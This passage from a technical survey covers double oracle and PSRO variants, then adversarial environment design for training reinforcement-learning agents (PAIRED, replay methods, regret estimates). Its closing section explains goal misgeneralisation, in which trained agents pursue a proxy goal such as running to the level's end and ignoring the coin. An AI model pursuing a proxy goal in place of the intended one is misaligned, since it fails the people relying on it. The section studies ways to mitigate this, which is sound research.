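The assumption about insertion costs can also fail. A newcomer is a best reply to the opponent's average play, so its record is always at least as good as that of any existing strategy, and even a small advantage per round can greatly increase its weight over a long history. Wang and colleagues used η = 1/11 in their experiments. At that rate, a newcomer that would have gained 0.01 more per round than the only existing strategy over 5,000 rounds enters with about 94 times that strategy's weight. It gets 99 per cent of the play, and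 the insertion cost is about 4.6. If later additions took an even larger share of the play, the costs could grow faster than the population.

Wang and colleagues measured a total cost per strategy of at most 1.03 in the two poker games. On random matrices, it peaked at 2.77 with 25 strategies per player and 3.96 with 250. These figures make the assumption plausible, but the runs used a fixed learning rate, whereas the bound requires a rate chosen to suit T and k.

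Wang and colleagues also tried dividing the exponent ητg by a discount β to stop newly added strategies from dominating. Setting β = 1 gives Virtual Double Oracle, and as β grows the method approaches a reset to equal weights. The table shows exploitability after 200 oracle checks per player, measured as half the sum of the players' possible gains and scaled by the largest payoff. In the rows with imperfect replies, the oracle replaced the best action with a random one at 10 per cent of decision points.

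| Game | Equal weights | Virtual Double Oracle | Best discount | Double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.0019 | 0.0018 | 0.0012 | about 0 |
| Leduc poker | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| Colonel Blotto | 0.026 | 0.092 | 0.009 | about 0 |
| Leduc, imperfect replies | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.017 | not tested |
| Goofspiel, imperfect replies | 0.208 | 0.300 | 0.155 | not tested |

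The equal-weights method differs slightly from the published Online Double Oracle because its oracle replies to the opponent's whole history instead of the period since the last addition. The best discount varied by game, and Wang and colleagues picked it after seeing the results, so someone solving a new game will probably do somewhat worse.

Surprisingly, ordinary double oracle, which solves each restricted game exactly, had the lowest exploitability in every game where it was tested (last column). When exact replies are available and the restricted games are small enough for linear programming, as in many route problems, there is little reason to use these learning methods instead.

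In a regret game, Virtual Double Oracle can weight new policies as before, because the benchmark V(z) cancels out. Weighting a new environment requires V(z). If nature's oracle underestimates V(z) by 0.01, the environment's weight after 5,000 rounds is too low by the same factor of 94. This is a serious problem when the benchmark comes from reinforcement learning. The results with imperfect replies are also discouraging, because without a discount the method did worse than resetting the weights.

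### Mixing at every decision point

None of these methods uses the fact that poker is played in steps. A pure strategy in poker specifies an action for every decision point, which is defined by what the player has seen and done so far. Double oracle and PSRO mix complete strategies, so a player draws one at the start of the game and follows it to the end.

*XDO* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) shows how wasteful this can be. In its example, player 1 chooses one of two rock-paper-scissors games, player 2 sees the choice, and they play that game. Player 2 has three actions at each of two decision points, and therefore nine pure strategies. PSRO added all nine in 122 of 150 trials with exact best responses.

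Extensive-Form Double Oracle (XDO) lets players mix strategies at every decision point. At each point, its restricted game allows any action that some strategy in the population would take there. If one strategy plays rock in the first game and paper in the second, and another plays scissors in both, the player can already combine rock in the first with scissors in the second.

If a best response uses only actions already in the restricted game, it can't improve on that game's equilibrium. Every iteration except the last therefore adds at least one new action, so the number of iterations is at most the number of decision points, counting the ends of the game. On the matching game with k states, where double oracle can add exponentially many strategies, XDO needs at most four iterations for any k.

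In Leduc poker, XDO reached an exploitability of 0.1 in less than a twentieth of the iterations PSRO needed. PSRO was still more exploitable after 150 iterations than XDO was after seven. The advantage was smaller when XDO learned its replies by reinforcement learning, because solving the restricted game also took a lot of training.

The number of iterations is a misleading measure of how much computation XDO needs, because its restricted games can be large. XDO solves them by counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which runs an online learner at every decision point. It also halves the permitted error each time it expands the restricted game. CFR's error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of learning steps, so each halving can require four times as many steps. After ten expansions, XDO could need about a million times as many steps as at the start. Tang, Dinh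 and colleagues (2023) prove in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* that XDO's total computation can therefore be exponential in the number of decision points.

Their solution is to call the oracles after a fixed number of learning steps, even if the restricted game is far from solved. This makes the worst-case complexity polynomial, but the interval needs tuning for each game. *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates the interval from the size of the current restricted game. In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, a variant of this method that samples courses of play reached an exploitability of 0.005 after visiting 1.7 million positions on average. The fixed-interval method needed 3.6 million. A sampling version of CFR on the full game needed 43 million, though with a standard deviation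 of 45 million.

Another variant keeps the learners' records for old actions when the restricted game grows, and starts new actions with a small fixed value. Virtual Double Oracle instead calculates what a new strategy would have earned. In the enlarged Kuhn poker, keeping the records reduced exploitability by up to eight orders of magnitude. In several other games it made little difference, and there is no proof that it improves the rate.

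XDO is harder to apply to regret games because V(z) depends on the whole environment, including parts the agent never visits. Nature therefore generally has to choose the entire environment in its first move. This gives nature a single decision point with one action for each environment, so XDO may have to add environments one at a time, and only the agent benefits from mixing strategies at successive decision points.

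XDO also assumes that players remember everything they have seen. In a Markov decision process, memory doesn't change V(z), because an agent that knows the environment can act optimally without it. But memory can lower the minimax regret by helping the agent work out which environment it is in.

Route choice is an exception because regret there is a sum over edges and nature's best replies depend only on a comparison path. The restricted game could therefore let the agent use any path made of the edges found so far, and let nature build its comparison path in the same way. Every round before the last would add at least one edge for one of the players, so the number of rounds would be at most about twice the number of edges. This limit is about 40,000 rounds for the larger layered network, which has 10²⁰⁰ paths. The bound follows from the structure of route choice and is not a result of McAleer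 and colleagues.

### Choosing additions by their effect on the population

Double oracle replies to an equilibrium of the restricted game, which can be a very poor mixture in the full game. Anytime PSRO instead has each player use the mixture of its population that is least exploitable by any strategy in the full game. In a regret game, the agent's mixture would be the one that achieves

min over mixtures σ of the population of max over all environments z of expected regret.

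The old mixtures remain available as the population grows, so with exact calculations the agent's worst-case regret never rises. The method is called "anytime" because a user can stop it in any round without getting a worse answer than in an earlier one.

In round 4 of the three-policy game used to explain double oracle, the agent had only policies A and B, so nature played environment 3 with certainty and the lower bound fell to 0. Under Anytime PSRO, nature would instead mix the environments with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which guarantees a regret of 3.2 against every policy. All three policies are then equally good replies, so the population grows only if the agent's oracle breaks the tie in favour of C.

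These mixtures take more work to find because the algorithm has to test them against the full game. In practice, it shifts the mixture slightly, trains the opponent's reply a little more, and repeats. In a regret game, finding the agent's mixture therefore requires repeated searches for bad environments and good comparison policies within a single round. If the benchmark improves during the search, measured regret can rise, so the "anytime" property no longer holds for the reported figures.

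*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* goes a step further by comparing several possible additions. It measures each by population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the enlarged population can achieve. In each round, the algorithm, called Global PSRO, does the following:

1. Choose several mixtures of the current population, including the one that an ordinary PSRO rule would choose and others at random.
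2. Train a reply to each mixture, using one neural network that takes the mixture as an input.
3. Estimate the population exploitability that would result from adding each reply.
4. Add the reply with the lowest estimate, along with the opposing strategy found while testing it.

The estimate in step 3 can be too low if training fails to find a strong opponent. The algorithm therefore adds a penalty that is larger when the new reply has little weight in the population's best mixture, since such a reply is unlikely to have caused a real improvement.

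With exact oracles, Global PSRO keeps double oracle's guarantee of finishing in finitely many rounds. It also avoids slow progress on some of the games designed to be hard for rules that use only restricted payoffs. If one of those games has an equilibrium with a single strategy, the bound on the expected number of additions approaches four as the number of random mixtures increases.

The largest test was Goofspiel with 13 cards. The table shows estimated population exploitability for a given number of training steps, including the steps Global PSRO used to compare candidates. NeuPL is a rival method that also uses one network for many strategies, and its figures are for its best version at the end of training.

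| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million steps | 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| PSRO with restricted equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| NeuPL | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |

NeuPL was ahead early, but Global PSRO finished with about a third of NeuPL's exploitability. In smaller games, picking a candidate at random was one of the changes that harmed Global PSRO most, so the gain doesn't come just from training a variety of replies. In Kuhn poker, PSRO with the restricted equilibrium did as well as Global PSRO or slightly better, probably because the restricted game soon resembles the full one.

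Population exploitability is the exploitability of the best available mixture, which a user still has to find. The Goofspiel figures are estimates from learned opponents, so the true values may be higher.

In a regret game, population exploitability is half the gap between the best upper bound that the agent's population can secure and the best lower bound that nature's population can secure. Global PSRO could use this measure without changing its basic procedure, but it would have to repeat the hardest part of the problem, finding the worst environment, for each candidate. An error in V(z) could also change which candidate it selects, even though the bound it optimizes is supposed to prevent such mistakes.

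### Learning where to start

People who solve many similar games can also use past solutions to choose a better starting population. *CAP-DO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who inspects three targets while an attacker chooses three to attack. With 40 targets, each player has 9,880 possible actions. The actions stay the same across games, but the targets' values, the costs and the effectiveness of inspections change.

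CAP-DO (Contextual Action Proposal Double Oracle) trains a model on earlier runs of double oracle to predict which actions will be useful in a new game. It starts with the 50 highest-ranked actions for each player and then runs ordinary double oracle with exact best responses over all 9,880 actions. It accepts a solution only if the gap between the upper and lower bounds is at most 5 per cent of the payoff scale, so bad predictions can make the search longer but don't loosen this limit.

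With at most three rounds of additions, CAP-DO met this standard in 90.7 per cent of test games, compared with 52.7 per cent for a hand-written rule that also started with 50 actions per player. With up to ten rounds, it succeeded in every game and needed 4.4 best-response calls on average, while the hand-written rule needed 9.3.

Checking both bounds is essential. In a smaller version with 16 targets, a check that tested only whether the attacker could do better wrongly accepted 9 to 36 per cent of solutions, depending on the prediction model. The equivalent mistake in the regret game would be to stop because nature can't raise the regret, without checking whether the agent has a better policy.

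Preparation took about five minutes, mostly to solve 100 training games, and choosing the starting actions took about 0.12 seconds per new game. For a single game, running double oracle directly would be quicker.

CAP-DO applies unchanged to regret games if both oracles are exact and V(z) is recalculated whenever payoffs change. It would suit route planners who solve the same network every day with new cost intervals. Rangers who replan their patrols every month also face a series of similar games, but their learned oracles can't provide the exact bounds that make it safe to rely on a predicted starting population.

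## Training one policy in mazes built by an adversary

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) trains one neural network, the agent, to solve mazes while another network builds them. The builder receives a higher reward the further the agent falls short of what it could have achieved. Unlike the double oracle methods, PAIRED doesn't store a population of strategies for each player and calculate how to mix them.

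*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) introduced the problem of unsupervised environment design and PAIRED, a method that addresses it. A developer specifies which features of an environment can vary, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm chooses the settings to train on as the agent improves. Researchers have since applied the idea to goal misgeneralisation, where an agent pursues the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, and to environments that language models write as code.

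The simplest algorithm, domain randomisation, picks the settings at random. Dennis and colleagues point out that this treats all environments as equally likely. They also point out that a builder rewarded for low return follows Wald's maximin rule, while PAIRED follows Savage's minimax regret rule.

### Why a builder rewarded for low return seals off the goal

In the maze experiments, an agent that reaches the goal receives 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit), and an agent that runs out of time receives 0. Suppose the builder can choose between three mazes:

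| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Winding corridor | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the builder is rewarded when the agent's return is low, it walls in the goal. The agent then gets 0 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. A builder rewarded for the agent's regret chooses a winding corridor instead, because regret is zero in a sealed maze, where no policy could have done better.

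Dennis and colleagues also prove that if some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, minimax regret selects such a policy. They assume that the gap between the lowest return for success and the highest return for failure is larger than the spread of returns within either group. A policy that succeeds wherever possible then has regret smaller than the gap, while a policy that fails in a solvable environment has regret of at least the gap.

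The maze reward doesn't meet this condition. Rewards for success range from 0.1 to nearly 1, a spread of about 0.9, while the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. A policy that is fast in short mazes and fails in very long ones could therefore have lower maximum regret than a policy that solves every maze slowly.

The result also applies only to fixed policies, as another of their examples shows. There are five environments, and a return of 75 or more counts as success. Policy A returns 75 in all five. Each of five other policies returns 0 in a different environment and 100 in the other four. Dennis and colleagues use the example to criticise domain randomisation, which ranks the five risky policies higher because they average 80. Among fixed policies, A is the minimax regret policy, because its worst regret is 25 and the others' is 100. But an agent that picks one of the five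 risky policies at random has an expected regret of only 20 in every environment. This random choice is therefore the solution of the regret game, and it fails one time in five, although A never fails.

### A second agent in place of the unknown optimum

The builder's reward depends on the best achievable return, which nobody knows for a newly built maze. PAIRED estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist, which trains in the same mazes. Each round of training has four steps:

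1. The builder places the agent, the goal and the walls.
2. The agent and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's highest return minus the agent's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the builder and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the agent to lower it.

In some experiments, Dennis and colleagues trained each of the two agents on its own return and used regret only to train the builder. This led the agents to solve more complex mazes, probably because each agent's regret also depends on the other's luck.

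The estimate encourages the builder to make mazes just beyond the agent's ability. Suppose the antagonist can solve one maze in 25 steps and another in 200, with a limit of 250, and the agent fails both. The antagonist's returns are 0.91 and 0.28, so the builder gains more from the short maze. Once the agent can solve short mazes, the builder has to make longer ones.

This only works if the antagonist is good enough. When both agents fail in a solvable maze, the estimated regret is 0, the same as in a maze with no path to the goal. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in mazes with a locked door, some of which require the agent to fetch a key before it can reach the goal. The antagonist trains in the same mazes as the agent, so it is unlikely to know how to use a key either. When neither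 agent can use a key, the builder gets no reward for mazes that require one, and neither agent learns to use it. PAIRED's agent did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key.

Dennis and colleagues had worried that an antagonist that stopped learning would limit the builder. They tried using the best performer from a group of agents as the benchmark, but both versions did worse than the original.

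### What the equilibrium theorem covers

The main theorem about PAIRED assumes that the three networks are in equilibrium and that the builder and the antagonist are also a joint best response to the agent, meaning they couldn't increase regret even by changing their strategies together. The agent then plays a minimax regret policy. The proof treats the builder and the antagonist as one player who picks a maze and a comparison policy. This player gains exactly what the agent loses, so the minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games applies.

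The locked doors show why the joint condition is necessary. Suppose neither agent uses keys and the builder never requires them. If only the builder changes and starts requiring keys, both agents fail and the estimated regret stays at 0. If only the antagonist learns to use keys, it gains nothing because no maze requires them. No player can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But the agent's regret in a maze with a locked door could be close to 1. Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the agent does at least as well as the antagonist in every maze.

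Their proof of that weaker result also limits the main theorem, although they don't draw this conclusion. The agent can always copy the antagonist, which would make their expected returns equal, so the expected difference can't be positive at an equilibrium. If the joint condition also holds, no combination of maze and comparison policy can produce positive regret. With a single antagonist policy, the theorem therefore applies only when some policy has zero regret in every maze.

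The first route example has no such policy. An antagonist who doesn't know the costs does no better than the agent against nature's equilibrium mixture, so the estimated regret is 0 instead of 2.1, as with the alternative benchmark that Savage examined. The theorem covers such games only if the comparison policy can change with the maze.

Using the antagonist's highest return partly solves this problem. Suppose the goal is at the left or right end of a corridor, and the agent can't see which and has no time to turn back. Reaching the goal gives a return of 1. If the builder picks the side at random and both agents guess, the true expected regret is 0.5. With four attempts, the antagonist reaches the goal at least once with probability 15/16, so the estimate averages about 0.44.

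### The maze experiments of 2020

Dennis and colleagues used a grid with 169 free cells. The builder placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks. The agent saw only a five-by-five area around itself. They tested the agents on mazes designed by people, with ten attempts in each of five training runs. In a spiral labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40 per cent of attempts, compared with 10 per cent for agents trained against a low-return builder and none for those trained on random mazes. In a branching maze with many dead ends, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 per cent of attempts and the others in none.

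The comparison with random mazes was uneven because the random mazes were limited to 25 blocks, as Jiang, Dennis and colleagues note in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021). When both methods had 50 blocks, random mazes produced better agents than PAIRED did, and after about 500 million training steps those agents could solve almost all of the test mazes. The 2020 results are therefore good evidence against rewarding a builder for low return, but they only weakly support the claim that a learned builder was better than a random one.

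### Why training can circle the equilibrium

The theorem describes an equilibrium without showing that training reaches one, and Dennis and colleagues warn that multi-agent learning may not converge. The corridor with a hidden goal shows what can go wrong. Let p be the probability that the agent goes left and q the probability that the goal is on the left. The agent's expected regret is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

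This is the game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, p and q are both one half. In gradient training, each player shifts its probability slightly in whichever direction currently helps it, and both players move at once. Writing x = p − 1/2 and y = q − 1/2, expected regret is 1/2 − 2xy, and the updates with step size η are

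x ← x + 2ηy and y ← y − 2ηx.

Each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², by 1 + 4η². The players therefore spiral outwards from any starting point except the equilibrium itself. With η = 0.1, the first 32 steps take them slightly more than once around it:

| Step | Probability that the agent goes left | Probability that the goal is on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
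| 8 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

The agent starts by going left too often, so the builder moves the goal to the right. The agent learns to go right, the builder moves the goal back to the left, and the swings get larger. Smaller update steps make the swings grow more slowly but don't make them shrink.

The averages over a full cycle stay close to one half. Fictitious play and multiplicative weights use such averages to approach an equilibrium, and a population method can do the same because it stores the old strategies. PAIRED keeps only the latest networks, and averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their behaviour.

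Jiang and colleagues saw a mild oscillation in their own PAIRED runs. The builder's reward fell as the agent adapted, then rose when the builder found new mazes that exploited differences between the two agents. This could be cycling or a normal part of learning increasingly difficult mazes.

A second difficulty is that a single network has to represent the whole equilibrium mixture. Suppose the best mixture is to follow the left-hand wall throughout the maze half of the time and the right-hand wall throughout the other half of the time. An agent that tosses a coin at every junction doesn't play this mixture and may wander in circles. It has to toss the coin once and remember the result. PAIRED's agents have memory, so they can do this in principle, but they have to learn it during training. Double oracle only has to find the two policies, and a linear program then calculates their probabilities.

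### Replaying mazes with high regret

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) generates mazes at random instead of training a network to build them. It scores each maze by how useful it seems for training and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer. In each episode, the agent trains either on a maze from the buffer or on a new random one. Jiang and colleagues gave the method a regret-based score and analysed it as a game. With a buffer of 4,000 mazes, nature in effect has a population again, although the agent is still a single network.

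Their analysis led to a surprising change, which was to stop training on the new random mazes and use them only to find candidates for the buffer. The following example, based on one in their proof, shows why this can help. The table shows returns, and there are a great many "other" mazes:

| Policy | Maze 1 | Maze 2 | Every other maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
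| D | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The minimax regret strategy mixes A and B equally and has a worst-case regret of 0.5. Suppose half of the training episodes use random mazes, and the other half are split between mazes 1 and 2. A and B each return 0.25 on average, while C and D each return 0.3, so the agent mixes C and D, and its regret in mazes 1 and 2 rises to 0.7.

Jiang and colleagues prove that at equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret exceeds the minimum by at most 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns, where p is the share of training on mazes that maximise regret. At their replay rate of one half, this limit is the whole range, so it guarantees nothing. The limit falls to zero if the agent trains only on replayed mazes. But the proof applies only if those mazes have the highest possible regret, and the buffer contains only mazes that the random generator produced. Jiang and colleagues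 also say they can't guarantee that training converges.

They tested the methods on eight types of maze designed to be difficult, after training with a budget of 25 blocks, and on 20 racing tracks modelled on Formula One circuits. The table shows average test returns over ten runs:

| Training method | Mazes | Racing tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Low-return builder | 0.0 | not tested |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
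| PAIRED with replay | 0.4 | 293 |
| Random | 0.4 | 341 |
| Replay, also training on new random levels | 0.5 | 408 |
| Replay, training only on replayed levels | 0.6 | 534 |

The last method did best even though it used only half of the episodes for training. PAIRED did worse than random training in both tests. On the racing tracks, its builder exploited small differences between the two agents by drawing simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist. The agent eventually could no longer drive even the easier tracks of the original game.

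### What the regret estimates measure

Replay removes the need for an antagonist, but it still needs to estimate regret. One common estimate, maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), compares the agent's predicted return with the highest return it has ever achieved in that maze, R_max:

(1/T) × Σ over steps t of [R_max − V(sₜ)].

Here V(sₜ) is a network's prediction of the return from the agent's situation at step t. Another estimate, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which the agent did better than predicted, counting shortfalls as zero.

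Both estimates depend on accurate predictions. If an agent always earns the best possible return of 0.9 in a maze but the network predicts 0.6, the MaxMC score is 0.3, although regret is 0. If the agent has never solved a maze where a return of 0.8 is possible and the network predicts 0.2, the score is −0.2, although regret is 0.8.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found this kind of error in a simulated robot that navigates using laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels on which the robot's success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and compared those rates with the levels' scores. MaxMC correlated slightly with success, so it tended to be higher on levels the robot had already mastered. Positive value loss was only weakly related to how much the robot could still learn, and was high on many levels the robot had already solved. Rutherford and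 colleagues suspect that the predictions were poor because the robot saw so little of its surroundings.

They propose scoring levels by learnability instead, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always or never succeeds. Their method, Sampling for Learnability, typically tries 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and draws half of its training levels from them. It repeats the search every 50 updates.

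Researchers tested robustness by sampling 10,000 solvable levels and finding the ones on which each agent did worst. They then reran each agent on those levels so that bad luck in the first attempts wouldn't distort the result. Sampling for Learnability did better on the worst levels than PLR, random training and the other methods they compared. On the usual hand-designed mazes, most methods performed similarly.

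They also tested a version that scored levels by the agent's failure rate, 1 − p, and used only levels known to be solvable. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, this score is the true regret. It did as well as Sampling for Learnability on the single-robot task, which suggests that the problem was the estimates of regret, not regret itself. The same score did badly when the pool included unsolvable levels, because the agent always fails on those and they therefore get the highest score.

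Choosing levels by learnability carries no minimax regret guarantee. Levels with success rates of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same learnability, but with these rewards their regrets are 0.9 and 0.1. A solvable level that the agent never solves has the highest possible regret and zero learnability. Learnability can also be misleading when the agent lacks information. In the corridor with a hidden goal, an agent that guesses succeeds half the time, which gives the maximum learnability score even though the agent can't improve.

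### When learning stops below the maximum regret

The corridor also causes a problem when the builder maximises true regret. Suppose the builder can make either hidden-goal corridors, where a regret of 0.5 is unavoidable, or ordinary mazes, where the agent's regret is 0.3 but could be 0. The builder will make only corridors, so the agent never trains in ordinary mazes. The agent already achieves minimax regret, since its worst-case regret is 0.5 and no policy can lower that, even though it could still improve in ordinary mazes.

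Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) address this in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their stricter criterion, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, starts with the levels where regret is highest. It fixes the agent's behaviour in situations that can arise in those levels, then minimises the largest regret over the remaining levels, and repeats. In the example, the agent would keep guessing in the corridors and then learn the ordinary mazes. They prove that the resulting policies still achieve minimax regret. In their experiments, policies stopped improving early under ordinary regret training but continued to improve under their algorithm, ReMiDi.

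Double oracle also stops once neither player can gain, even if the agent could still improve in environments that nature doesn't use. But its agent oracle can search all permitted policies without first learning from each type of maze, so it is less likely to get stuck before reaching the minimax value.

### Making gradient training converge

In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) prove that their algorithm converges in a zero-sum game if the objective is strongly concave for the builder. Strong concavity means that the builder's payoff curves downwards as it changes its probabilities, so it has a single best mixture against any particular agent.

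The corridor game lacks this curvature. For any fixed p, expected regret is linear in q, so the builder keeps pushing q towards 0 or 1 unless p is exactly one half. Subtracting (q − 1/2)² from the builder's payoff penalises it for favouring one side and changes its update to y ← y − η(2x + 2y). With the same step size of 0.1, the spiral now turns inwards, and the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 8 per cent per step on average. Rewarding the builder for spreading its probability over many levels has a similar effect.

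The drawback is that the builder no longer maximises regret alone. The corridor's equilibrium stays the same because the game is symmetric, but in general the builder will spend some training time on levels with lower regret. This may help when learning stalls, but it ties training less closely to the worst case.

The agent's problem is also harder than in this example, because a neural network's expected return isn't a concave function of its weights. The usual convergence results for such problems guarantee only convergence to a stationary point, where small changes to the weights make no first-order improvement. The policy there may be far from the best available. The zero-sum assumption also excludes a builder that maximises learnability, because learnability isn't the agent's loss.

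### A better estimate, and mazes built during exploration

Mead and colleagues returned to the regret estimate in January 2026. Their score, maximised negative advantage (MNA), uses the most promising point that the agent reached during an attempt. If the maze is deterministic and V gives the true expected returns, then

regret ≥ max over t of [rewards up to step t + γᵗV(sₜ)] − V(s₀),

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose an agent expects 0.2 at the start. It finds the key, opens the door and reaches a place from which it would expect 0.7, but then wanders off and runs out of time. Ignoring discounting, another agent could have repeated the same steps and expected 0.7, so the regret is at least 0.5. MaxMC would miss this if the agent had never reached the goal, because R_max would be 0.

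The practical version averages several such comparisons along the route to reduce errors in V. It also scores any maze the agent hasn't solved as zero, since V may be too high when the goal is sealed off. Solvable mazes that the agent can't solve yet therefore also score zero, although regret can be highest in them.

Mead and colleagues also returned to a learned builder, but theirs fills in the maze as the agent explores it. This method, Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen), rewards the builder after each part of the maze, which makes it easier for the builder to learn which walls caused the regret. Agents trained with DEGen solved 96 per cent of standard test mazes, compared with 34 per cent for agents trained with a builder that used the same MNA score but completed the maze in advance.

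Building the maze as the agent moves through it changes the game, because DEGen's builder can respond to the agent's moves. In the original regret game, nature's choice can't depend on which strategy the agent has drawn. If the agent guesses left in a corridor with a hidden goal, DEGen's builder can put the goal on the right and cause a regret of 1 instead of 0.5. Randomising therefore protects the agent less, so the minimax theorem for the original game doesn't apply directly.

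The table compares average solve rates over eight runs. ACCEL is a replay method that makes small random changes to high-scoring mazes. In Sokoban, the agent must push boxes to storage locations.

| Method and score | Standard mazes, 13 × 13 | Key mazes, 13 × 13 | Key mazes, 17 × 17 | Key mazes, 21 × 21 | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.76 | 0.52 | – | – | 0.00 |
| Sampling for Learnability | 0.88 | 0.68 | – | – | 0.02 |
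| PLR, MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | – | – | 0.36 |
| PLR, MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | – | – | 0.51 |
| ACCEL, MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| DEGen, MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

The sizes refer to the training mazes. MNA helped most in the key mazes, where it nearly tripled PLR's solve rate. But in Sokoban, ACCEL did much better with the older MaxMC score. Mead and colleagues suggest that MNA's ability to pick out difficult levels matters less there because many solvable random levels are already difficult.

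DEGen's clearest advantage was in the largest key mazes, where random generation rarely produces a maze that requires the key. At 17 × 17, it performed about the same as PLR. It took about 26 hours per run on the smaller mazes, compared with 7 for PLR and 6 for ACCEL. Mead and colleagues gave every method the same number of agent updates, so the table doesn't show how well the replay methods would have done with the same computing time.

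## Minimax regret training against goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which an agent stays competent in unfamiliar environments but pursues the wrong goal. It can happen when another goal, called a proxy, requires nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal on most training levels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, they trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

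The reward in this game was correct, because the agent received it only for the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this kind of failure, goal misgeneralisation, from goal misspecification, in which developers or users give a system an imperfect version of the goal they intend.

More varied training can reduce goal misgeneralisation. Agents did much better when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. But a developer who doesn't know what the proxy is may not know which levels to add. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes having the adversarial environment chooser search for the levels where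 the agent's regret is highest.

### Why average return tolerates the wrong goal

Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner during training. "Go to the corner" is then a proxy for "go to the cheese". A level separates the two goals if some policy that is optimal for the proxy is not optimal for the intended goal. Levels with the cheese in the corner don't separate them, while most levels with the cheese elsewhere do.

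In this example, the best possible return is 1 in every level, and a mouse that misses the cheese gets 0.

| Policy | Return, cheese in corner | Return, cheese elsewhere | Average, 1 per cent elsewhere | Average, 50 per cent elsewhere | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Find the cheese, with a few wrong turns | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
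| Find the cheese by the shortest path | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the cheese is outside the corner in 1 per cent of levels, the corner policy has a higher average return than a mouse that looks for the cheese but takes a few wrong turns. Its average is also only 0.01 below the best possible, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum could settle on it. If nature maximises regret, it moves the cheese out of the corner, because the corner policy has a regret of 1 in those levels and 0 in the others. Nature doesn't have to do this every time, because the imperfect cheese-seeker has the higher average once the cheese is outside the corner in more than 2 per cent of levels.

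Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version for returns between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of separating levels in training, and β their larger share after deployment. Suppose that in each separating level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return for the intended goal. If α is at most ε and training guarantees only an average return within ε of the maximum, training can produce a policy that is optimal for the proxy after deployment. Its average return for the intended goal after deployment is more than βC below the maximum.

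The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses no return in levels that don't separate the goals and at most 1 in those that do, so its average training return is at most α below the maximum. In the example, if 90 per cent of levels after deployment have the cheese elsewhere, the corner policy's average return falls to 0.1.

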